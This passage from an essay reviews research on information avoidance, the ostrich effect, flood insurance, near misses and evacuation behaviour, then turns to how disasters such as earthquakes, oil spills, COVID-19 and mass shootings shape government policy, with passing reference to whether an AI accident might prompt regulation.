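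So the result would have been useful to them. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) had already found that people with a shorter life expectancy because of the disease complete less education and job training. They estimated that a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy is associated with a college completion rate about 4 per cent lower.

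Declining the test can still be sensible. No treatment prevents the disease, nobody can unlearn a bad result, and people may be happier spending twenty years not knowing than waiting to fall ill. But someone who declined for that reason would still plan for an even chance of illness, perhaps by retiring a little early. The people in the study planned as though the chance were close to zero, which looks more like denial. Oster and her colleagues explain this with a theory that people hold comforting beliefs and accept the somewhat worse decisions that result, much as in the economic models described earlier. Inertia could also explain part of it, since many people retire at the usual age whatever they expect.

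Here, people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, whereas Buteau's claim implies that those with most cause for alarm should be the most reluctant to find out. Early symptoms may have made it harder to stay hopeful, or made planning more urgent. The data came mainly from a project that enrolled people who had not taken the test, so it left out anyone who had already rushed to take it.

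*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews many such cases. It counts avoidance as "active" only if a person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the first virus, and 16 per cent did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most of them considered more serious. Avoidance tripled with the more threatening result, as Buteau would expect, but most people still would not pay $10 to avoid it.

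Researchers can easily mistake inconvenience for dread when no price is involved. Golman and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18 per cent of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Only 23 per cent of these said they were afraid of it, or about 4 in every 100 people tested. Some of the others may not have wanted to admit to fear. But Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, found something similar without asking about motives. She offered people in rural Malawi randomly chosen sums to collect their results. Without payment 34 per cent did, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. A small payment would not overcome strong dread, so many of these people had probably just put off the trip.

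People can also avoid information that has already reached them. In experiments by Brock and Balloun, described by Golman and colleagues, participants listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more eagerly for a speech that rejected the link between smoking and cancer than for one that supported it, while non-smokers pressed it more eagerly for the speech that supported the link. Non-smokers had no smoking-related illness to fear, so fear cannot explain their preference, and it may not fully explain the smokers' preference either.

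### Who avoids medical news

Offer and colleagues pooled 92 studies and six survey data sets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 per cent had avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The rate varied by disease.

| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
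| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |

Avoidance is lowest for a disease that patients can manage and highest for Alzheimer's and Huntington's, which nobody can cure. This fits Witte's theory, which predicts that people turn away when they see nothing they can do. But the intervals overlap, and the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three small studies. The Huntington's figure is also much lower than the share of people who actually forgo the test, possibly because some people say they would want to know and later change their minds.

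The differences between individuals are better evidence. People who felt able to manage their health avoided information less (*r* = −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). So did people who trusted the medical system (−0.25), while fatalists avoided information more (0.20). The perceived threat of the disease was unrelated to avoidance, with a correlation of 0.00 across 19 studies of 32,510 people.

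This counts against the view that people steadily avoid information more as the danger grows. It does not rule out the too-much-fear hypothesis, though, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. If 40 per cent of people who saw little threat avoided information, 20 per cent of those who saw a moderate threat, and 40 per cent of those who saw a severe one, the correlation could also be zero. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, which suggests that a sense of threat leads some people to seek information and others to avoid it.

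Most of these studies were observational, so it is unclear whether confidence makes people willing to learn or learning makes them confident. Their definitions of avoidance also vary, from refusing a test to staying away from doctors. Someone who stays away because he distrusts his doctor may not be in denial.

Whether people avoid information about a danger may depend more on how much the information upsets them than on how large they think the danger is. *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic* reports a survey of 1,059 people about how they followed news of the pandemic. The more distressing they found the information, the more they avoided it, and distress predicted avoidance better than distrust did. Among equally distressed people, those with more general anxiety avoided it slightly less. Someone who switches off the evening news because it upsets her may still believe in the virus and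 stay at home.

### Investors who stop looking

Surveys depend on what people say, but investment companies record whether customers log in. In Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, the authors' model begins with an investor who hears how the market has done and decides whether to check her own account now or later. Let *p* be the market news, positive or negative. Looking makes it hit harder, by a factor of 1 + α. Not looking softens the blow but leaves a share θ of it for later, because she is slower to get used to her new wealth. If she is indifferent to risk, the advantage of looking now is

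(α − θ)*p*

When α is larger than θ, she should look when the news is good and wait when it is bad. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. After a 10 per cent fall, looking feels like a loss of 15 and waiting feels like a loss of 12, a difference of 3. After a 30 per cent fall, the difference is 9. If only feelings mattered, her motive to look away would grow with the shock. But a bigger market move may also make the information more useful, which would give her a stronger reason to look.

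Karlsson and colleagues tested the idea with two sets of records. Between 2002 and 2004, Swedish savers checked their state pension accounts about 9,800 times a day on average, not counting visits on which they changed their investments. They checked 120 to 140 more times, or just over 1 per cent more, when the stock index was 1 per cent higher relative to its average over the previous four days. Customers of the American investment company Vanguard logged in about 417,000 times a day, and 18,000 to 23,000 more times when the market was higher by the same amount.

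Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. None of the owners received quarterly paper statements. Logins fell by 9.5 per cent on the day after the market fell. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one, so most logins had no immediate practical purpose. After a good week, more people checked their accounts on both Saturday and Sunday, although the markets were closed. Unlike the others, people who held only bonds looked more when shares were falling, presumably because they could enjoy having stayed out of shares.

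After a daily market fall of up to about 3 per cent, these investors logged in less than on the day after an unchanged market, but after larger falls they logged in more. The feelings in the model would not by themselves predict this increase. The estimates of Sicherman and colleagues imply about 7 per cent more logins after a one-day drop of 7 per cent. Even investors whom they had identified as habitual "ostriches" looked more after extreme falls. This response to mild and extreme losses is nearly the reverse of Buteau's claim. But the extreme days were few and mostly in late 2008, so the finding may be specific to that financial crisis.

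Not looking is also a poor sign of disbelief, because an investor who avoids checking their account after a crash usually knows that the market has crashed. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their shares even when they already know it. They look because they enjoy it, and it would be natural for them to avoid looking when it is unpleasant. *The Ostrich in Us* describes bank customers who log in more when their balance changes from negative to positive.

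Avoiding news of investment losses may even be wise for a saver who will not need the money for twenty years. Investors who showed the ostrich effect traded less in falling markets, and so had fewer chances to sell in a panic. Avoidance is harder to justify for a customer with an overdraft, who may also be protecting his peace of mind but is likely to lose money because the charges keep growing while he isn't looking.

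### How a flood fades

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied flood insurance policies and large regional floods across the United States. The number of insured households jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its pre-flood level. In communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with ones that were, the number rose a third as much.

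A reasonable household should worry somewhat less as dry years pass. If a family knows that its street has flooded twice in 50 years, it might put the risk at 4 per cent a year. Another flood the next year raises the estimate to 3 in 51, or about 6 per cent, and ten dry years then lower it to 3 in 61, or about 5 per cent. If a family remembers only the last ten years, and those were dry, its estimate jumps from zero to 10 per cent after a flood and returns to zero once that flood is more than ten years old. Gallagher found that flood insurance purchases best fit a model in which people learn sensibly from floods but forget them, or never fully knew about earlier ones. Gallagher notes that homeowners neglect these older floods even though detailed maps summarise the risk.

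People who buy insurance after a flood have plainly not denied the flood, but some may have bought it for reasons other than what they learned. The American government requires many recipients of disaster aid to buy flood insurance, and Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, found that this rule explains part of the rise in flood insurance after hurricanes.

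*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) bears more directly on whether a shock can be too large. It found that half of new policyholders dropped their cover within about two to four years. People who had made small flood claims tended to keep their insurance longer, while those who had made large ones tended to drop it sooner. This pattern resembles Buteau's curve, but insurance records cannot show whether denial caused it. A badly flooded family may instead sell the house, run short of money, or reason that such a flood will not come twice.

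Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed American properties have no flood insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes the choice as one between a certain cost and a chance of a much larger one. A 1 per cent chance of a flood each year is easy to ignore, but it adds up to a 26 per cent chance over a thirty-year mortgage. A family that thinks only one year ahead can go without insurance even if it accepts the risk shown on a flood map.

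### When luck looks like safety

A near miss can make people less likely to protect themselves. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) gave some participants information about earlier storms that could have done damage but by luck had not. These participants were less likely to choose flood insurance, and the same was true of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, similar information made people less willing to evacuate. Telling participants the probability of damage did not remove the effect.

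A household can learn how strong its house is by surviving a storm, but only if the storm hits the house. Suppose the owners think their roof is equally likely to be weak, and fail in 60 per cent of direct hits, or strong, and fail in 10 per cent. They should expect a 35 per cent chance of damage from a direct hit. If the roof survives one, they should lower that estimate to about 25 per cent. If the storm turns out to sea instead, the estimate should stay at 35 per cent, and owners who feel safer are mistaking good luck for evidence that the roof is strong.

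How people describe the event can reverse this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. For example, a homeowner could truthfully be told either that her house came through the storm untouched or that a tree landed a metre from her daughter's bedroom.

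Expertise offers limited protection against judging decisions by their outcomes. In an earlier experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster only by luck. Participants rated the manager almost as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much higher than after the failure.

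Participants in these experiments had nothing of their own at stake, and someone whose own house was in a hurricane's path might think harder. They also had little reason to be frightened, so denial is an unlikely explanation for their error. People can make the same kind of error about a warning event that causes little harm, because many will see only that the system held.

### What a heart attack changes

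A heart attack is among the most personal warnings a smoker can get, and quitting is a clear remedy for those who survive. In *Mortality Risk Reduction Associated With Smoking Cessation in Patients With Coronary Heart Disease*, Critchley and Capewell (2003) pooled earlier studies and found that patients who quit had about a 36 per cent lower risk of death than those who kept smoking.

Kotseva and colleagues (2016) interviewed 7,998 patients in 24 European countries for *EUROASPIRE IV*, at least six months after a heart attack or other serious coronary problem. Among those who had been smoking at the time, 49 per cent still smoked. The rest had stopped, many times the share of smokers who quit in an ordinary year. The researchers tested patients' breath for carbon monoxide, so patients could not easily hide a recent cigarette. But only about half of the selected patients came for an interview,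 and those who had gone back to smoking may have been more likely to stay away, so the true share of quitters could be lower.

A study of American adults suggests that most patients who carry on smoking do not deny that it harmed them. In *Do Smokers Respond to Health Shocks?*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2001) compared people's estimates of how long they would live, made before and after they fell ill. After an illness linked to smoking, smokers lowered their estimates more than former smokers or people who had never smoked did. They reacted less strongly to other illnesses, so they seem to have understood what the smoking-related illness meant.

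Some of them believed it and still did not stop. Nicotine is addictive, and a smoker who has failed to quit five times has reason to doubt that a sixth attempt will work. Helplessness explains his behavior better than denial does. Some patients may well be in denial, but a doctor who tries to frighten patients further risks telling the others what they already believe.

### Weather and climate opinion

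The cause of a heatwave is less obvious to the people living through it than the link between smoking and a heart attack is to a smoker whose doctor has explained it. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on whether unusual weather changes what people think about climate change. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events.

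They also warn against relying on people's own accounts of the weather. Someone who already worries about climate change may remember a summer as unusually hot, while his sceptical neighbour remembers an ordinary one. In a survey of both, reported experience would be correlated with concern, although the concern came first. Weather records avoid this problem, but people still choose where to live, and places with similar weather often have similar politics.

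*Extreme Weather Event Attribution Predicts Climate Policy Support Across the World* (Cologna et al., 2025), a larger and more recent survey, combined answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries with data on extreme weather. Living where more people had been exposed to such events mostly did not predict support for climate policies, but thinking that climate change had made the events worse did. Supporters of those policies may be readier to blame climate change, so this does not prove that a better explanation of the events would increase support. Still, people can accept the facts of a flood without seeing it as a warning of a larger risk.

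### Leaving a burning building

Denial should be easiest to see when people have only minutes to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 survivors from the two World Trade Center towers by telephone. Its 2005 report, *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, estimates that about 87 per cent of the people in the towers got out, including more than 99 per cent of those below the floors the planes hit.

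Most people in the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 did not head for the stairs at once. In the North Tower, which the first plane struck, half the survivors from floors well below the impact took more than about three minutes to start leaving. They talked to colleagues, collected their things, made telephone calls and helped others. *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers 1 and 2* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) found that seeking more information was one of the things that delayed people.

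Denial does not easily explain why these people sought information, since someone who cannot bear the truth should avoid anyone who might confirm it. Checking before acting is often reasonable. If only one alarm in a hundred means a real fire, and a smell of smoke is twenty times as likely in a real fire as in a false alarm, someone who smells smoke after hearing the alarm should put the chance of a fire at about 17 per cent. Stopping to ask a colleague does little harm if there is no fire, but the delay may be very dangerous if there is one. The colleague may also be waiting for somebody else to look worried, as the students in the smoke-filled room did.

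People can also delay because they trust officials. After the first plane hit the North Tower, many people in the South Tower began to leave. At about nine o'clock, officials announced that the South Tower was secure and that people could return to their offices. The second plane struck roughly three minutes later. Anyone who went back upstairs had believed a false assurance from the people in charge, which is nearly the opposite of denying a warning.

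Panic, in the sense of people trampling each other to escape, also seems to be rare. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, collected accounts from survivors of the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system. The survivors described strangers helping one another far more often than selfish behaviour, although many had feared they would die. They may have preferred to remember the kindness, and the accounts exclude people who died. This exclusion is a small problem for evidence about the lower floors of the World Trade Center, where almost everyone survived, but a much greater one for the floors at and above the impacts.

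Writers on disasters often attribute slow evacuations to "normalcy bias". Omer and Alon (1994), in *The Continuity Principle*, used the term for underestimating how likely or extensive a disruption will be. They used "abnormalcy bias" for underestimating how well people cope once disaster strikes. An official who withholds a warning because he expects a stampede is showing abnormalcy bias, and may cause a delay that others will attribute to normalcy bias.

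The term "normalcy bias" is useful to planners as a description of how people try to fit a strange noise into an ordinary day. But it does not explain why they do so, and writers can apply it to someone who has heard fifty false alarms, someone following instructions, and someone who is terrified and pretending otherwise, though only the last is in denial. The term also encourages judgment in hindsight, since nobody accuses people of normalcy bias for ignoring an alarm when there turns out to be no fire.

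### Rejection, forgetting and false reassurance

Some people do reject bad news outright. The best example here is the optimism of people at risk of Huntington's disease, and some people will pay not to learn a test result. But most of the other failures came after people had accepted what happened. Homeowners bought insurance and then let it lapse, smokers understood their illness and kept smoking, and people who had escaped harm by luck thought they had been safe.

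Researchers cannot rank these failures precisely, because a lapsed policy and a refused blood test are different kinds of failure. They may also undercount denial, since people who avoid a subject are likely to avoid surveys about it. In the German flood survey described earlier, 9 per cent of those who received a warning found it hardly credible. If such people were only half as likely as others to answer the survey, their true share would be about 17 per cent, nearly double the reported figure but still a minority.

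How people's response falls short depends on who was hurt. A warning event hurts few people or none, so most people who hear of it will resemble the unflooded communities in Gallagher's study more than the flooded ones. They will have seen the disaster on television, but their own homes will be intact. Many will respond for a while, though less than victims do, and some will take the outcome as proof that existing protection works.

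If forgetting is the main problem, a remedy has to take effect while people still remember. Michel-Kerjan and his colleagues suggested flood insurance contracts that last several years and stay with the property rather than the owner. A family would then have to decide only once, soon after a flood, and would still be covered when the memory had faded.

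## What governments do after disasters

A law can protect a whole country much as a long-term insurance contract protects a family. A building code, for example, binds even builders who have never felt an earthquake. But legislators usually have to pass the law while the public is still paying attention. Whether they do seems to depend more on who holds power and who has a proposal ready when the disaster strikes than on the size of the disaster.

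### How a disaster opens a policy window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory, which describes government as three streams of activity. The first is problems competing for officials' attention, and the second is policies that people have already worked out and want adopted. The third is politics, meaning which party is in office, what interest groups want, and what politicians take the national mood to be. A "window" for change opens when the three streams come together.

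Suppose a ferry sinks because its crew left a door open. If engineers have already drafted a rule requiring door alarms, and the transport minister is eager to act, parliament may pass it within months. If nobody has a draft, the minister may respond to the same number of deaths by ordering an inquiry, and news coverage will have faded by the time the inquiry reports.

Kingdon wrote that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way", but Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, found that many do not. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will draw. He defines such an event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, and affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have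 little chance to prepare their own account of what happened.

Birkland (1998) reported in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then often try to contain the issue or widen it. After an oil spill, for example, a company would like people to discuss one careless captain, while environmental groups would like them to discuss all tankers.

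Surprise helps both sides in this contest. DeLeo, Birkland and their colleagues say that sudden events are consistently influential. But if nobody could have foreseen the event, the people responsible can blame bad luck.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some drew more political attention than others of the same kind. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), list the factors in his model: news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spread, how many people and groups spoke up, and their attitude toward existing policy.

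The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributed to earthquakes involving more politics. He also found that witnesses before Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims when they were discussing a particular earthquake, and otherwise mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane.

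Newspaper coverage of earthquakes and hurricanes shows a similar difference. For his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland analysed *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 345 earthquake stories, 210 were not about a particular earthquake, and many discussed the danger of a larger one. Only 13 of 376 hurricane stories were not about a particular hurricane. Journalists wrote about hurricanes mostly when one was coming or had just struck.

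Birkland thinks organised expertise explains much of this. Natural disasters rarely produce mass movements, so progress depends on specialists who keep working between disasters. A large community of seismologists and engineers worked on earthquakes, and they had allies in Washington such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977. The much smaller group of hurricane specialists did not get a windstorm programme until 2004, and Congress modelled it on the earthquake one.

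The hazards also differ in ways unrelated to lobbying. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane in time for people to leave, but they can't do this for an earthquake. Birkland thinks this makes people dread earthquakes more and gives them more reason to prepare. Engineers can also make buildings safer against earthquakes, while reducing hurricane damage often means restricting where people build, which is unpopular. Because all these differences favour action on earthquakes, comparing the two hazards can't show how much the experts contributed. But the comparison fits poorly with the view that dread produces denial, since people dreaded earthquakes more and also did more about them. Perhaps they acted because they had a remedy they could accept, as Witte's theory of fear and efficacy would predict.

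### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Birkland found that public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. The company and its critics offered competing explanations for the spill, including an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference, but Congress still passed the law.

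Ten years earlier, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down, frightening the country but releasing little radiation. According to Birkland, the accident had intangible effects and produced less concrete results than the oil spill, and the political arena was already highly polarised.

Neither accident killed large numbers of people, so the death toll cannot explain the difference. Television viewers could see oil on a beach, but not a dose of radiation. Legislators had also been arguing over oil spill bills for fourteen years, and the spill gave them a reason to settle. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each interpret the nuclear accident as support for what they already believed, as both groups did in Plous's experiment.

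After Three Mile Island, federal regulators tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. A count of major laws would miss both changes and make the response look weaker. People who hope for a warning event in AI may make the same mistake if they look only at legislation.

### How lessons build up

Birkland's lecture matches California's and the nation's earthquake measures to the earthquakes that prompted them. The table shows a selection.

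| Earthquake | Measures that followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Zoning around faults (1972), hospital safety (1973), Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
| Several, including Alaska in 1964 and China in 1975 | National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act (1977) |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Law on unreinforced masonry buildings (1986) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | California Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act and a law on essential services buildings (1986) |
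| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bonds for strengthening public buildings (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | Programme to strengthen or replace hospitals (1994) |

California's legislators acted in response to the Mexico City earthquake, even though it did no damage in California. For them it was fully a warning event, because it harmed other people and gave evidence of a danger at home.

After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, boosters, the people who promoted California's cities, denied the danger, and they did so again after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925. This was hard to keep up in 1933, when an earthquake damaged the Los Angeles area. Some boosters may have convinced themselves that the ground was safe, but people with land to sell can also deny a danger they believe in. Their denial did not stop others from learning. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, and after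 the 1925 earthquake local officials recognised that building codes had to take earthquakes into account.

According to DeLeo and colleagues, research by Kristin O'Donovan suggests that policy windows open as people accumulate experience of a problem, and that single events tend not to open them. Experience in neighbouring places can also count. One explanation is that each disaster leaves something governments can use after the next one, such as a research institute, a draft bill or a few officials who know the subject.

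Chance could produce much the same pattern. If every disaster had a 20 per cent chance of leading to a law, and nobody learned anything between disasters, five disasters would still have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one law. To show that lessons accumulate, researchers would need to find that a fifth disaster is more likely to bring reform than a first one of similar size. The growth of earthquake engineering makes this plausible for California. The evidence is weaker for hurricanes. Birkland found only one, Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as the earthquakes did. After Andrew, Florida revised its building code, changed how it enforced the code, and set up a fund to cover catastrophic losses.

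Politicians can also learn from experience to prefer relief to prevention. Birkland argues in *Lessons of Disaster* that the Clinton administration learned from the mishandling of Hurricane Andrew that fast relief brings political benefits. Disaster specialists want more mitigation, meaning measures taken before the next event to reduce damage, such as stronger buildings and limits on construction in floodplains. A study he cites found that each dollar spent on mitigation saves four. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for mitigation spent less than 2 per cent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. States could draw on that programme only after a disaster. By then, officials and residents were concentrating on rebuilding, a time when they think least about the next disaster but could prepare for it most cheaply.

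### September 11 and Hurricane Katrina

The attacks of September 11, 2001 shocked Americans, and the government responded quickly and on a large scale. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that part of this response left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

He first points out that intelligence agencies had failed to detect the plot, and that immigration controls and military planning also had weaknesses. But emergency workers did reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon, considering the scale of the attacks. Little about the event suggested that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which supports local authorities in disasters, needed reorganising.

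Congress put FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security in 2002 but left out the FBI and the CIA, the agencies with the most influence over whether a terrorist attack succeeds. Birkland argues that FEMA was politically weaker than those agencies and could not mobilise enough supporters to resist the move.

Congress also moved responsibility for preparedness from FEMA to another part of the department. Federal money helped local agencies buy equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, which for most towns were much less likely than a flood. Planners in Washington issued a new national response plan from the top down, although local officials usually lead the response to a disaster. The plan was only months old when Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and overwhelmed the authorities in Louisiana.

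Birkland acknowledges two weaknesses in this account. First, FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, and by mid-2001 the Bush administration had ended Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for natural disasters. Second, Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, including the FEMA of the 1990s, and New Orleans failed to carry out its own emergency plan. We can't test whether the old system would have handled the storm better. But his main claim is that attention and money moved from natural hazards to terrorism, and the evidence for that shift doesn't depend on Katrina.

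In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back its preparedness duties, but Birkland wrote in 2009 that the chance for larger changes had passed because the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan now dominated politics. The September 11 attacks had distorted preparations for Hurricane Katrina, and Katrina led to only a partial correction. Without having to deny any risk, officials focused on the danger they had just seen and neglected a more likely one.

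### COVID-19

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was mostly not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it built up over weeks and struck the whole world, and because officials knew about it before the public did. They cite reports that President Trump understood early how serious the virus was but played it down. If so, he was not in denial in the sense used here, since he believed the virus was dangerous and misled others about it.

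They also measured how often members of Congress mentioned new diseases, using official records of speeches from 1995 to 2020. For each disease, they estimated how much mentions rose when worldwide cases in a three-month period went up by one standard deviation.

| Disease | Increase in cases | Increase in mentions in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza | about 8 | 32% |
| SARS | about 685 | 16% |
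| COVID-19 | about 1.7 million | about 70% |

The COVID-19 figure is probably too low, because models of this kind usually estimate changes in the logarithm of a count, and on that scale the result is closer to a doubling. Even so, attention was far from proportional to harm. Eight cases of avian influenza could draw so much attention because Congress was worried about what the virus might become.

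The contrast between avian influenza and COVID-19 is sharper in the laws. The avian influenza outbreak that began in 2003 never caused more than 120 human cases a year or became the feared pandemic, but policymakers still reviewed how the government organises itself for health emergencies and who is legally liable for vaccines. COVID-19 had killed more than 2.3 million people by the time DeLeo and colleagues wrote. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including one that authorised $2 trillion in spending, and it passed the first just two days after its introduction. The laws paid for tests, treatment, sick leave, loans and unemployment benefits, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

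People needed relief in 2020, and the researchers stopped counting in the middle of the emergency. They expected wider reforms once it passed. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but that is a modest change next to $2 trillion in relief. The comparison with avian influenza suggests that a threat can be easier to prepare for while it is still small, because the money isn't yet needed for victims.

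A very large disaster can also use up the capacity to respond to it. Members of Congress worked from home for much of the spring of 2020, postponed most other business, and lost many of the informal meetings where they pick up ideas. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) make a related argument about money in *Defocusing Disasters*. In their model, a climate disaster makes people more eager to cut emissions because the risk is on their minds, but it also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding, which leaves less for climate policy. A disaster may therefore slow that policy.

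An invented example shows how the two effects can combine. A government has 20 units of money to spend after its fixed commitments. In a quiet year, voters want it to spend 3 on prevention. After a small flood they want 12, and the government can afford this because repairs cost only 5. After a huge flood they want 18, but repairs cost 16, which leaves only 4. Spending on prevention rises from 3 to 12 and then falls to 4, an upside-down U like the one Janis predicted for fear, even though voters take the danger more seriously each time. A rich country can borrow to spend more, as the United States did in 2020, but a poorer one may not be able to.

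*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) suggests that a huge shock can also do harm by weakening the public's response to later disasters. It argues that the pandemic did this through a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation. The evidence is Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards.

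Six storms is a small sample, and hurricanes vary so much in strength and where they land that stronger storms before 2020 could explain some of the fall. Google's figures also measure a topic's share of all searches, so interest in hurricanes can appear to drop when people search more for other things. Numbing could explain the finding, but a change in how people follow the news could explain it equally well.

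### Mass shootings and the party in power

Mass shootings in the United States allow a better test, because there have been many of them, at unpredictable times, and fifty state legislatures can respond. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) counted 169 incidents between 1989 and 2014 in which someone shot dead at least four people, leaving out gang and drug crime and most killings within families. They also collected all 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

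One study compared changes in gun legislation in states that had a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. A mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by 2.3 per cent. Deadlier shootings therefore led to more bills, and there is no sign in these figures of a death toll beyond which legislators turned away from the issue.

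Legislators also responded more to deaths in mass shootings than to other gun homicides. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths in those years, but by a rough estimate, a single death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. The number of bills also rose with television coverage, but shootings with more victims get more coverage, so the effects of coverage and the number of victims are hard to separate.

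The effect of a shooting on gun laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Luca and colleagues found that the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting where Republicans were in control, but they found no significant effect where Democrats were. They also found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, although those estimates were imprecise.

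The researchers paid people who did not know the study's purpose to read summaries of the laws and sort them. Two readers judged each law, and they agreed only 52 per cent of the time. The results on loosening and tightening therefore rest on the 37 per cent of laws that both readers classed as loosening or both classed as tightening. The study also cannot detect effects on the whole country at once, because it compares states with one another.

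Republican legislators accepted that the shootings had happened and were terrible, so their response was not a case of denial. Many concluded that more people should be armed. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state allowed more teachers to carry guns. "The bad guys will never know when the good guys are there," one representative said, explaining the law. Florida's Republican legislature had also raised the minimum age for buying a rifle a few weeks after the attack. That is consistent with another finding of the study, that both parties tightened gun laws after shootings with ten or more deaths, though that finding rests on only 11 cases.

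Luca and colleagues suggest that organisation helps explain the pattern. In the period they studied, gun rights supporters were more likely to write letters and give money, and gun control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. This imbalance can change, and Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates to have specific policies ready whenever the issue returned to the news. Their opponents were also organising, and more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new restrictions.

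Voters did not necessarily want what their legislators did, and an event can move the people closest to it in the opposite direction from their government. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. But a county is a small part of a state, and legislators from other counties may lose nothing by loosening gun laws.

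### Whether regulation is "written in blood"

Engineers and safety officials often say that regulations are "written in blood", meaning that each rule exists because someone died. If this were generally true, it would be a reason to expect a serious AI accident to bring regulation. Some good examples support the saying. California passed a law on school buildings in the same year that the Long Beach earthquake wrecked schools, and airport security changed throughout the world after September 11. In cases like these, the new rules match the failure so closely that coincidence seems unlikely.

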